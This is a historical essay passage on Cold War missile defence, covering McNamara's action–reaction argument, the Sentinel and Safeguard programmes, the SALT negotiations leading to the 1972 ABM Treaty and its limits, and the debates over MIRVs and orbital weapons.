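| Lighter Nike-X, no Soviet response | 15 million | 15 million |
| Lighter Nike-X, Soviet Union adds 200 mobile missiles | 90 million | 75 million |

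McNamara expected Soviet planners to act on the figures in the second column. If the United States could strike first and lose only 15 million people while killing 70 million, Soviet leaders could no longer rely on retaliation to deter it. They would have to build more missiles, the United States would have to enlarge its defence, and each side would spend $30–40 billion without becoming safer. This argument holds even if offence is not cheaper than defence, provided that Soviet leaders are determined to keep their ability to retaliate and can pay for it.

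The best evidence for action–reaction was how the United States had already responded to Soviet defences. McNamara thought these defences were "not worth a damn", but the Pentagon had responded to them, and to the larger ones it feared, with new submarine missiles, multiple warheads and about $1.2 billion of work on decoys and similar devices. McNamara acknowledged that "we have over-reacted". General John McConnell of the Air Force argued that $2.5 million spent on offence could make the Soviet Union spend $80 million on defence, and McNamara said he had been making the same point about Nike-X.

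There was also evidence against this claim. The Soviet Union had sped up its missile production before the United States had deployed any defence, so it must have had other reasons for building missiles. In early 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that Soviet decisions about offensive missiles depended less directly on an American defence than officials assumed. This seems a fair criticism of the word "inconceivable", though it does not show that the Soviet Union would have ignored Nike-X.

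McNamara's draft of 2 December advised against deploying a missile defence for any purpose at that time. At the meeting in Austin, Johnson kept asking for a middle course, and McNamara offered a limited system as a fallback, partly to give the government time to find out whether Moscow would negotiate. In a later version, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he wrote that such a system might be worth its cost of about $4 billion. The technology had not changed in the few weeks between drafts, but McNamara had told the president that refusing any defence would be very hard politically. He expected about 40% of Congress to follow the senators who strongly favoured a defence and only 25% to oppose it.

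### Kosygin's objections at Glassboro

Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* records that on the morning of 23 June Kosygin told Johnson that the excessive growth of offensive weapons mattered much more than defences. At lunch McNamara urged limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. Kosygin was willing to discuss the two together, but seems to have believed that the Americans mainly wanted to stop defences.

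Kosygin was also shocked that McNamara had recommended offensive weapons because they were cheaper than defensive ones, and accused the Americans of a commercial approach. He had made the same complaint to the British earlier that year. According to a declassified record of that conversation published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, he asked what kind of philosophy was concerned with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". In another National Security Archive (1967) extract, Kosygin said he fully understood that defences could stimulate new offensive weapons, but he thought that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would become impossible and mankind could live in peace.

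Kosygin's position was more reasonable than American accounts suggest when they portray him as baffled. The United States had between two and a half and three times as many warheads on ballistic missiles as the Soviet Union, and planned to have nearly 7,000 by 1976. An agreement that stopped defences while those plans went ahead would have left the Soviet Union worse off. His hope that defences could be perfected was much less reasonable, because it ignored decoys, radar blackout and saturation. Good but imperfect defences could still make a first strike more attractive.

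He had political reasons for delay as well. At their lunch on 25 June, according to the State Department's record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin asked how the United States could cut military spending while the Vietnam war was costing it more than $20 billion. He did not see how serious disarmament talks could succeed until that war and the Middle East crisis were settled.

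In August, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, gave a more private explanation. He said it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak in front of so many people instead of to Kosygin alone, according to a record at the National Security Archive (1967). He also indicated that the Soviet government had debated the matter at length, and that diplomats found it hard to answer the technical arguments of those who opposed an agreement, apparently the military. Kosygin may therefore have been defending a policy that his government had not settled.

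### McNamara's speech in San Francisco

On 18 September 1967 McNamara explained American nuclear strategy to news editors in San Francisco. He said the United States needed an "assured-destruction capability", the ability to destroy an attacker's society in a second strike, and that planners had to base their forces on the worst plausible case (*"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, 1967). He calculated that 400 one-megaton weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging over a megaton each.

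The argument about arms races followed from these requirements. Each side would prepare for what the other might be able to do, because new weapons take years to build and intentions can change. In passages reproduced by Arms Control Wonk (2014), McNamara said that even "realistically potential actions" by one side would trigger reactions by the other, whatever either intended. He had argued in Austin that a heavy American defence would therefore lead the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to cancel it. He also warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, in which pressure grew to build far more of a system that worked well than was prudent.

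McNamara then announced that the United States would build Sentinel, a "thin" missile defence costing about $5 billion and intended to stop a small Chinese attack.

The two halves of the speech can be reconciled because the Soviet Union could afford to overwhelm a thin defence, while China had no intercontinental missiles yet and might take a long time to build many. In his December memorandum, McNamara had estimated that 25 Chinese missiles would kill about 4% of Americans without a defence and none with one. Against 100 missiles, the defence would reduce deaths from 10% to between 2% and 6%. By this reasoning, damage limitation might work until a rival had the money and determination to build enough missiles to overwhelm the defence.

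But the same memorandum had said that it was not entirely clear the United States needed a defence against China, and that it could wait because the defence would take less time to build than the Chinese missiles. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, which made the danger seem closer, but American politics probably influenced the timing more. Rathjens and Kaysen write that Johnson had reason to fear that the Republicans would attack him in the 1968 election for failing to deploy a system. According to the Office of the Historian, McNamara had told the president that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, but he still thought deployment was wrong.

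Some supporters saw Sentinel as a bargaining chip. A RAND analyst told Time that a country needs cards to play in negotiations: "We were missing a card. This is it." The Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, opposed a heavy defence but accepted the thin one for a similar reason.

Soviet planners could not be sure that Sentinel would stay thin. It used the same technology as Nike-X, and the United States could add interceptors more quickly than it could build the radars and factories. Rostow (1967) noted in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that the system would also protect some American missile silos from Soviet attack. McNamara had predicted that cities left out of a light defence would demand to be included, pushing the cost to about $40 billion over ten years. His account of how rivals plan implied that Moscow had to prepare for that larger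 system.

### Sentinel's neighbours

Many people in the cities chosen for protection did not want it. In 1968 Mack, a member of a group of critics at the University of Washington, wrote to newspapers and officials in other cities to find out where the Army planned to build. At least seven of the first ten announced locations had proposed sites very close to population centres, according to *Stopping Sentinel* (2019). Representative Brock Adams of Seattle put Mack's report into the Congressional Record. People who had shown little interest in nuclear strategy now had to consider living beside nuclear-armed missiles.

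Scientists gave these residents technical arguments, and politicians added strategic ones. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, called Sentinel the "Edsel of ABM's", after a car that had failed badly in the 1950s. In the Minnesota Historical Society's *HUMPHREY OPPOSES DEPLOYMENT OF SENTINEL ANTI-BALLISTIC MISSILE SYSTEM AND URGES ARMS NEGOTIATIONS*, former vice president Hubert Humphrey warned that the system would probably upset the nuclear balance and force another round of weapons building. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) issued a statement against Sentinel that March.

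In *The Politics of ABM*, the political scientist Wildavsky (1969) observed that supporters of missile defence, who had usually believed in nuclear deterrence, were now challenging it, while critics on the left had become the firmest defenders of deterrence. This suggests that some people chose their theory of stability to suit their view of the weapon.

President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard in March 1969. The first two of its 12 planned sites would protect missile silos near Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, far from the cities where the protests had begun. The change also answered part of the strategic objection, since defending silos helps a country to retaliate. But Lang (2017), in *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, also lists protecting the population against a Chinese attack and against accidental launches among Safeguard's missions.

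In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the administration's favour. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) attributes the weak support in Congress to concern about the arms race, the influence of the arms industry and the system's technical problems. Senators could have voted no for any of these reasons, so the tie is poor evidence that half the Senate had accepted McNamara's theory.

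### Before the talks

The two governments had planned to announce arms talks in August 1968, but Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the eve of the announcement. Talks began in Helsinki in November 1969.

By then the American leadership had moved away from McNamara's view. In May Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had told the president that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest", because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective after an American first strike. Burr notes that Kissinger also worried that a president facing such retaliation might lose resolve in a crisis. In Austin, Wheeler had made a similar case for superiority. Nixon and Kissinger wanted a limited defence, and hoped to use Soviet fears of it to obtain limits on Soviet offensive missiles.

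Soviet thinking had moved the other way. In the first round of talks, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, worried that missile defences were destabilising, much as McNamara had tried to tell Kosygin. Technical failure may have contributed. In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that Moscow had cut back its plans for defending the capital, probably because it recognised that a determined attacker could saturate or exhaust the system.

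Nixon and Kissinger did not notice how far Soviet interest in missile defence had declined. In January 1970 Kissinger advised that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system against attacks by third countries, and Nixon wrote in the margin: "This is what they will insist on."

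## The ABM Treaty and why both sides signed it, 1969–1974

Nixon's guess about what Moscow wanted may have shaped the first American offer in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which covered offensive missiles as well as defences. In May 1969, in the memorandum expressing doubt about the value of an ABM ban, Kissinger had told him that an agreement should preserve at least equality and ideally an American edge. In March 1970 Nixon asked officials to prepare four possible proposals, set out in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*. One allowed defences on the scale of Safeguard, two allowed either no defences or a single site at each capital, and the fourth focused on phased reductions.

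In April the American delegation offered to let each side defend only its capital. This suited the Soviet Union much better, because it was already building a defence around Moscow, while the first American Safeguard sites were meant to protect missile silos. The administration would have to give up those sites and ask Congress to pay for a defence of Washington, which few members wanted.

Nixon's reasons for making the offer are unclear. Burr suggests that he and Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* points to the Pentagon, where Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, had concluded by the autumn of 1969 that Congress would not soon pay for all 12 sites. They therefore wanted to hold the Soviet Union to whatever level Congress would fund. Both accounts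 could be true, because officials often support the same offer for different reasons. Kissinger himself told Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, in August 1971 that he could not understand how the United States had come to accept the capital-only option.

The Soviet delegation showed interest almost at once. On 28 April Laird warned that a leak could have a "serious impact on the Safeguard debate in Congress", since members would see less reason to pay for a large system if Moscow would settle for a very small one. The Soviet side firmly repeated its acceptance in August.

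### Four sites against one

The talks then stalled over offensive weapons, partly because Moscow wanted to count American nuclear aircraft based in Europe. In December 1970 it proposed an agreement on defences first, with offensive limits to follow. *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press) points out that this would have let the Soviet Union keep modernising its missiles. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on dealing with both together.

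The Senate's debate in the summer of 1970 suggested that Congress might fund more sites if they protected only missile silos. Laird and Packard began to regret the April offer. In March 1971 the American delegation proposed four sites for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. Nixon had told Secretary of State William Rogers that he wanted the negotiating position to match the administration's budget requests. He knew his negotiators thought four to one was hopeless, but he hoped to make Moscow worry that Safeguard would grow into a defence of the whole country.

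The Soviet delegates thought the proposal absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to their earlier offer. Washington reduced its demand to three sites against one, then to two against one. In the same conversation with Brown, Kissinger admitted that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to hold out for them because the administration had asked Congress to fund them and because they put pressure on the Soviets.

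Kissinger had by then opened secret talks with Ambassador Dobrynin, bypassing the delegations. These led to Nixon's announcement on 20 May 1971 that the two governments would negotiate a separate agreement on defences, together with a freeze on some offensive forces. This was a compromise between Moscow's demand to settle defences first and the American hope for one comprehensive agreement. Dobrynin wanted the announcement to treat capital-only defence as settled, but Kissinger refused, so the two sides argued about sites for another eleven months.

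The disagreement over ABM sites ended after three negotiators discussed a compromise on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland. Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, suggested to the Soviet negotiators Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov that each country might have one site at its capital and one at a missile field. On 22 April 1972 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, read these terms to Henry Kissinger in Moscow as a response to an American proposal, and Kissinger accepted them.

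Laird had recommended the same arrangement eleven days earlier. In a *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, Kissinger had advised waiting, but he thought the idea deserved serious consideration if it would bring Soviet submarine missiles into the freeze, "since our primary purpose is to constrain the Soviet offensive forces". Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972.

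### What the treaty allowed

The text is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. Its first article bars each party from deploying a defence of its whole territory or providing a base for one. Later articles and a set of agreed statements turn this into specific limits:

| | Forbidden | Still legal |
|---|---|---|
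| Sites | Any defence outside the permitted areas, each with a radius of 150 km | Two areas at least 1,300 km apart, one at the capital and one at a missile field; only one area after 1974 |
| Interceptors | More than 100 interceptors or 100 launchers at a site; rapid reloading; several guided warheads on one interceptor | Modernisation within these limits, and 15 more launchers at test ranges |
| Radars at the sites | Radars beyond the permitted number | Six small radar complexes at the capital; two large and 18 smaller radars at the missile field |
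| Other radars | New early-warning radars, except on the country's edge and facing outward | Radars for tracking objects in space or checking compliance |
| Sea-, air- and space-based systems, and mobile ones on land | Development, testing and deployment | Research in laboratories |
| Air-defence missiles and their radars | Giving them the ability to stop long-range missiles, or testing them for it | Defence against aircraft and shorter-range missiles |

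The negotiators spent much effort on radars because interceptors depend on them, and large radars take years to build and are hard to hide. They therefore tried to ensure through the treaty that any attempt at a nationwide defence would start with long and visible construction.

The parties also had to stop each other from building such radars and calling them something else. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), they measured a radar's potential by multiplying its average power in watts by its antenna area in square metres. With some exceptions, modern phased-array radars could not exceed three million. A radar with a 100-square-metre antenna and an average power of 30 kilowatts would reach this limit. In May 1972 the Soviet negotiators tried to raise the figure to 50 million, perhaps under pressure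 from their military, but gave way just before the summit.

The treaty relied on national technical means, such as satellites, to check compliance. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal anything from them, and set up a commission to discuss suspicious activity. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the parties understood the ban on developing certain systems to begin when work moved from the laboratory to field tests, because satellites could not see into laboratories.

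The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests". On 9 May 1972, Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years. They reached no such agreement, yet in a joint review in 1977 both governments concluded that the treaty was working and needed no amendment.

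On 3 July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a protocol that reduced the number of sites each country could defend from two to one. Congress had refused to pay for a defence of Washington, and the Soviet Union had little interest in defending a missile field, so each gave up a site it was unlikely to build. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks in North Dakota, though each could change its site once. The United States activated Grand Forks in October 1975 and shut it down within months because the protection did not seem worth the cost.

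### Lasers and other future technologies

Gerard Smith worried that an agreement listing only interceptors, launchers and radars would let either side evade its limits by inventing another kind of defence, such as lasers. In July 1971 J. Graham Parsons, the State Department's representative on the delegation, acknowledged that laser defences sounded like science fiction but sympathised with Pentagon officials who thought it unwise to block new technology. Ronald Spiers, who directed the State Department's political-military bureau, argued that limiting one kind of defence and leaving others unrestricted would intensify the arms race.

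At a meeting in August the Joint Chiefs opposed restrictions, Packard supported them, and Kissinger wanted to put off the question because such weapons would not be usable until the 1980s. Nixon then told the delegation to seek a ban on sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based systems, whatever technology they used. He exempted research and development on fixed land-based lasers because his administration was interested in them. He also forbade the negotiators to discuss the subject in detail, to avoid drawing Soviet attention to this interest.

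The Soviet delegation resisted at first. Aleksandr Shchukin, a scientist on its team, said that no serious treaty had ever prohibited something unknown, and asked why the treaty should ban new components that might do the same job more cheaply. The two sides settled the matter in early 1972. They defined an ABM system by its purpose, as one that counters long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Garthoff had proposed "currently" so that the definition would also cover systems made from other parts. In a separate agreed statement, the two sides promised to discuss and agree on limits if anyone created a defence "based on other physical principles".

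The American negotiators read the treaty as prohibiting even the testing of a laser weapon in orbit. Either party could develop and test one at a fixed site on land, but could not deploy it unless both parties amended the treaty. The Reagan administration later disputed this reading.

### Stability or advantage

Maurer links people's aims for arms control to their beliefs about what causes war. Those who blame arms manufacturers and militarism seek disarmament, those who blame particular weapons seek stability, and those who blame particular states seek an advantage over them. He finds that nobody in the American government seriously considered disarmament as a reason for the ABM Treaty in the early 1970s, although campaigners later adopted the treaty as a step towards cutting nuclear arsenals. The officials who shaped the treaty were divided between seeking stability and seeking an advantage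 over the Soviet Union.

The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency argued for stability. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a memorandum of 13 March 1970, Spiers recommended "a MIRV ban and very low ABM levels". His recommendation is consistent with a worry about first strikes, which both weapons could encourage. Smith, who also directed the agency, would have preferred to ban missile defences altogether. James Cameron, a historian of arms control, writes that the agreements of 1972 fitted Schelling's idea of what arms control was for.

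But Spiers and Smith did not make the final decisions. In 1969 Kissinger had opposed an ABM ban because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective, although a believer in stability would support a ban for that same reason. He had also argued against a MIRV ban, and the 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs. In June 1972 he told members of Congress that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. He may have come to believe this, but he was also trying to get the treaty ratified, and his private message to Nixon in April had been about Soviet missiles.

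*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, from Kissinger's office around May 1972, makes a much more competitive case, arguing that the freeze stopped some Soviet programmes and no American ones. It estimates that without the freeze the Soviet Union could have 80 to 85 modern missile submarines in five years, whereas the agreement allowed 62. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, but MIRVs would raise the number of warheads on its Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to 2,100.

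The limit on Soviet defences was also very valuable to the United States. Each of the 41 American missile submarines carried 16 missiles, and the new Poseidon missile could carry ten warheads. A single submarine armed with Poseidon could therefore launch 160 warheads, enough to overwhelm the 100 interceptors the treaty allowed around Moscow even if every interceptor worked.

The notes were meant to help defend the agreements in Congress, so they stress what the United States had gained. The proposal for four sites against one is stronger evidence that some officials wanted an advantage, because they pressed for it in private and even though it caused delay. Maurer adds that Laird and Packard wanted the treaty to keep testing legal, although a total ban would have been easier to check because any test observed would have been a violation. The two men accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating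 so that the United States could keep improving its technology until domestic politics allowed a larger defence.

This explanation has weaknesses too. The treaty allowed both countries the same number of sites and interceptors, and the Pentagon failed to win an exception for a new system of thousands of short-range interceptors beside missile silos. Packard also supported the ban on future space-based weapons, and Burr thinks his support may have been decisive. This is odd, because Packard thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. The exemption for research on land-based lasers makes it less odd, but someone interested only in advantage would presumably have kept the option of space-based weapons as well.

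Maurer also treats the right to withdraw as a concession to officials who saw the treaty as temporary. Kissinger's office told Congress that the United States could leave if the Soviet threat grew. The clause itself is weaker evidence of such a concession, because the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests had nearly the same wording, with three months' notice instead of six.

The pursuit of advantage explains how the White House and the Pentagon bargained, but it explains the treaty itself less well. They repeatedly sought more than Moscow would get and then accepted equal terms, which suggests that something limited what they could demand.

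### A Congress that would not pay

In *The Double Game* (2018), Cameron argues that domestic politics was the constraint. Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon hid their private views on the arms race and used whatever strategic language the public and Congress would accept. When support for missile defence fell abruptly in 1969, Nixon had to give up the system he wanted. In a conference paper, *Sold Out* (2016), Cameron adds that Nixon and Kissinger had first courted hawks in Congress and the press to maintain that support, because they needed missile defence as a bargaining chip.

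American documents show that Kissinger's staff doubted Congress would fund the missile defences that the treaty limited. In January 1971 two of them, Helmut Sonnenfeldt and Wayne Smith, told him that Congress was "highly unlikely" to fund a defence of the country and might stop Safeguard altogether. They saw an agreement allowing only defences of the capitals as a plausible excuse for abandoning the four Safeguard sites meant to protect missile silos. In May 1972 Kissinger's office wrote that full Safeguard could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances". If that was right, the administration used the treaty to obtain Soviet limits in return for giving up sites it was going to lose anyway.

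Congress was sometimes less of an obstacle. It paid for the first two sites, and in 1970 it seemed willing to fund more, which led Laird and Packard to ask for four. A shortage of money also cannot explain why the negotiators spent months on space-based weapons that nobody was ready to build. Some senators opposed Safeguard because they feared an arms race, so the stability argument may have influenced the treaty through them even if it did not persuade Nixon.

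American domestic politics cannot explain why Moscow signed. In January 1970 the State Department warned that if Congress rejected the next phase of Safeguard, Moscow might have almost no incentive to limit defences, because there would be no American system for it to negotiate away. Soviet officials could read about Congress's doubts in the newspapers, and they still wanted the agreement. Either they feared what a later Congress might fund, or they had their own reasons for limiting defences.

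### Doubts that the systems worked

Even some of those responsible for Safeguard had doubts about it. On 5 March 1969, shortly before Nixon announced the system, Packard told him there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead", according to National Security Council (1969) minutes. Kissinger's aide Laurence Lynn (1970) reported in *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense* that in January 1970 a panel of White House science advisers judged Safeguard's components worse for protecting silos than alternatives under study.

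Kissinger (1970), in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard*, told Nixon that the main contractor, Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to leave the business. Officials had blamed bad publicity, but there were now signs that the company doubted the system was adequate as designed. In January 1971 Sonnenfeldt and Wayne Smith reported an estimate that, against the worst Soviet threat expected in 1979, four sites would save only about ten more of the United States' 1,000 Minuteman missiles than no defence at all.

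A system that would save 1% of the missiles it was supposed to protect was much easier to give up. But poor performance does not explain why the two governments needed a treaty. Each could have stopped building on its own, and each should have been happy to let the other waste its money. Yet Kissinger's office, in its notes, called limits on Soviet defences critically important to American retaliation. Officials could think Safeguard was nearly useless and still worry about what a larger Soviet system might do in ten years, because they planned for the worst case on both sides. A treaty was valuable because neither side would have to guess how much the other's defence would improve.

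### Why Moscow changed its position

Semenov's view of missile defences in 1969 was nearly the opposite of Kosygin's in 1967. The political scientist Emanuel Adler attributes the change to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share a theory of how things work. American strategists and scientists developed the case against missile defence, persuaded their own government, and passed the argument to Soviet colleagues, notably at the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides had met since 1957. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, adds that the effect of such contacts depended on how the Soviet state worked. Outsiders had few ways to reach its leaders, but once the leaders accepted an idea, they could carry it out with little opposition.

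On 30 November 1971 the Soviet delegation proposed that the treaty explicitly forbid a defence of national territory. Gerard Smith reported this to Kissinger as "evidence" that Moscow had accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. Since the Americans had not asked for this wording, the proposal is the best sign in the documents that Soviet officials had adopted the idea for themselves. But Smith's delegation also suspected that the Soviet negotiators were offering a broad promise to avoid the detailed limits on radars and future weapons that the Americans wanted.

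Other documents fit the learning explanation less well. In June 1970 Kissinger reported that Moscow had in mind a limited agreement that would allow defences only against attacks by third countries. The Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* records that Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside this. A government could accept vulnerability to the United States and still want protection from China, just as McNamara had recommended in 1967 that the United States defend itself against China but not the Soviet Union. In December 1970 Moscow proposed reaching an agreement on defences first, which would have stopped Safeguard while Soviet missile production continued, so the Soviet leadership may have been seeking an advantage.

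The timing also weakens the case that scientific contacts changed Soviet policy. Soviet and American scientists had been meeting for ten years when Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument in 1967. The meetings may have made Soviet leaders more receptive, but the shift by 1969 probably had another cause. In those two years the United States committed itself to building a defence and began testing MIRVs, which would make the Moscow system much easier to overwhelm.

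If the Soviet Union cut back its missile defences around Moscow because an attacker could overwhelm them, as the CIA believed in August 1970, it gave up very little by signing the treaty. The limit of 100 launchers would have allowed even the 96 that American intelligence had counted around the city in 1966. On this reading, Soviet leaders gave up defences they no longer expected to build and stopped an American programme that might have improved.

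This evidence is limited because the analysts inferred the Soviet motive, which they called "probably" technical, from the construction they could observe. The Soviet Union could also have cut back because of cost, or to spend the money on missiles. It kept its Moscow system for decades, which suggests that somebody thought it useful, perhaps against China or an accidental launch. The technical explanation may also be hard to separate from Adler's, because the weaknesses the CIA had in mind, saturation and exhaustion, were among the objections American scientists had been raising. Soviet engineers could have learned about them from their own tests, from American colleagues or from both.

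Historians have few of the Soviet papers that might settle the question. On the American side, the State Department's collection on SALT draws on White House tapes as well as memoranda, and its *Preface* (2010) reports that officials withheld only one document in full. On Soviet motives, Maurer cites a history by two former Soviet officials and post-Cold War interviews with retired officers and others, and calls the evidence "limited and mixed". Some of it suggests that Soviet leaders still hoped for a margin of superiority.

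Most of what is known about the Soviet position comes from American notes of what Soviet diplomats said. The diplomats had good reason to use arguments Americans liked, and they did not speak for everyone at home. Grinevsky and Kishilov secretly wore recorders when they met Garthoff so the Soviet military could check that they had not given away secrets. In January 1972 Grinevsky hinted that other members of his delegation, presumably officers, were refusing to accept limits on future systems. Historians still do not know who ordered the cutback at Moscow, what persuaded the military to accept the treaty, or whether the Politburo ever discussed the idea that defending a country could make war more likely.

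## Weapons given up and weapons built, 1963–1983

In the years around the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union also gave up several offensive weapons, some by agreement and others without one. They went ahead with other weapons that were more dangerous according to Schelling's theory. The comparison is useful because officials who spoke about stability in much the same way made opposite decisions.

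### The nuclear-powered cruise missile

Project Pluto was an American attempt to build a reactor that could power a cruise missile. The reactor would heat the air rushing through it, and the expanding air would push the missile forward. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* describes one proposed design that would have flown 21,300 km, more than halfway round the world, at a height of 300 metres and three and a half times the speed of sound. It could have carried up to 26 thermonuclear bombs.

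A test reactor for the SLAM cruise missile ran at full power in May 1964, and the US government cancelled the project in July. According to *SLAM*, a history of the missile, the Defense and State Departments ended it because they considered it "too provocative", and many people feared that the Soviet Union would feel compelled to build one too. Chapman University's *Project Pluto* adds that intercontinental missiles had become reliable and that no existing defence could stop them. The cruise missile was also expensive and might have had to fly low over allied countries, and nobody had a good answer to what would happen if it went out of control.

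The missile was provocative, but it would not have been very good at disarming an enemy because it would have taken nearly two hours to fly 8,000 km, whereas a ballistic missile takes about half an hour. Ballistic missiles already gave the United States a faster and cheaper way to deliver the same bombs, and this probably mattered more than any fear of a Soviet copy. The Soviet Union never fielded such a missile during the Cold War, but it had ballistic missiles too, so this is poor evidence that American restraint influenced it.

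### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In October 1963 both superpowers supported a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the ban binding. President Johnson pushed the treaty through despite resistance from the military (Kieninger, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, 2016).

The treaty gave neither side a way to inspect the other's satellites, so each could track an object in orbit but could not be sure whether it held a bomb or a camera. They could accept this because neither had much use for a bomb in orbit. In low orbit, a bomb passes over its target only at certain times, is harder to aim than a missile, and may break down where nobody can repair it.

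But the Soviet Union wanted something similar. Between 1965 and 1971 it tested a version of its large SS-9 missile that put a warhead into low orbit and brought it down before it completed an orbit. This fractional-orbit system could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. McNamara said in November 1967 that it did not violate the treaty, since the weapon would not complete an orbit and the tests had probably not carried nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union kept 18 launchers until 1983.

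A weapon suited to surprise attacks on bomber bases and command posts was arguably more destabilising than a bomb that circled the Earth for months. The two governments had banned the orbiting bomb, which they did not need, but the Soviet Union built the surprise-attack weapon, which fell just outside the ban.

### How one missile threatens several

A missile with MIRVs carries its warheads on a small manoeuvring stage, often called a bus. After the main rockets burn out, the bus releases the warheads one at a time, changing its speed or direction between releases so that each falls on a different target.

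Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead and one side fires 500 missiles, it destroys about 300. It then has 500 left and its enemy has about 700, so the attack has reduced its own force more than its enemy's. If every missile carries three warheads, the same 500 missiles deliver 1,500 warheads. The attacker can aim two at each of 500 silos and one at each of the others, destroying about 720 missiles. It then has 500 left and its enemy has about 280. This calculation leaves out submarines and bombers, and assumes that the first explosion at a silo does not destroy the second warhead before it arrives.

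Soviet missile defences were at most half the reason the United States developed multiple warheads (MIRVs), which McNamara had described as part of an over-reaction to those defences. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, told the Senate in 1968 that planners had first wanted MIRVs because they had more targets than missiles, and had then found that MIRVs could also overwhelm a defence. Laird said in 1969 that Congress had been funding the work before anyone knew about the Moscow system. Leitenberg quotes both men in *The Origin of MIRV* and adds that MIRVs were also useful to McNamara because they let him cover more targets while refusing the armed forces' requests for more missiles.

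By the summer of 1969, Foster was stressing penetration instead. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969) records his argument that American MIRVs were stabilising because they preserved the ability to retaliate, while Soviet MIRVs aimed at Minuteman silos were destabilising. The argument had some merit because the American warheads were small and not yet very accurate, but Soviet planners could hardly rely on them staying that way.

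The physicist Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, thought that nobody could have stopped MIRV, because several independent lines of technology were leading to it. Leitenberg disagrees. Even when engineers can build a weapon, somebody has to ask for it and pay for it. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union showed that it could eject a second vehicle from an orbiting satellite, which required some of the same technology, but it did not deploy MIRVs until the mid-1970s.

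### The test ban that failed

In 1969 opponents of MIRV had a practical reason to seek a ban before either side had tested the weapon enough to trust it. Each side could observe the other's missile tests from a distance and see several warheads separate, but once the missiles were in their silos, satellite photographs could not show how many warheads each one carried. The United States had carried out seven flight tests of MIRVs on Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and planned 21 more over the next year.

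A ban on testing could have been evaded. Witnesses told the House subcommittee that the Soviet Union might test the bus while releasing only one warhead, or hide a test from radar in a cloud of metal strips. The subcommittee thought extra rules on missile launches could deal with this, and urged the administration to seek a freeze in SALT. In the House, 113 members sponsored resolutions calling for a freeze, and the Senate later voted 72 to 6 for an immediate suspension of new offensive and defensive deployments.

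Within the administration, Gerard Smith proposed that both sides stop where they were, with no MIRVs, no missile defences and no new launchers. He warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency pointed out that 400 Soviet SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman silos. Even Laird briefly agreed that a ban was in the American interest, but he had changed his mind by September 1969.

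Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep MIRV. According to Burr, Kissinger had argued in May 1969 that a ban would leave the United States with fewer warheads to retaliate with after a Soviet first strike. This is a reasonable argument that MIRV helped stability, though it would have applied equally to Soviet MIRVs. In private, Nixon called MIRV the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

In April 1970 both sides put forward a ban:

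| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | Refused |

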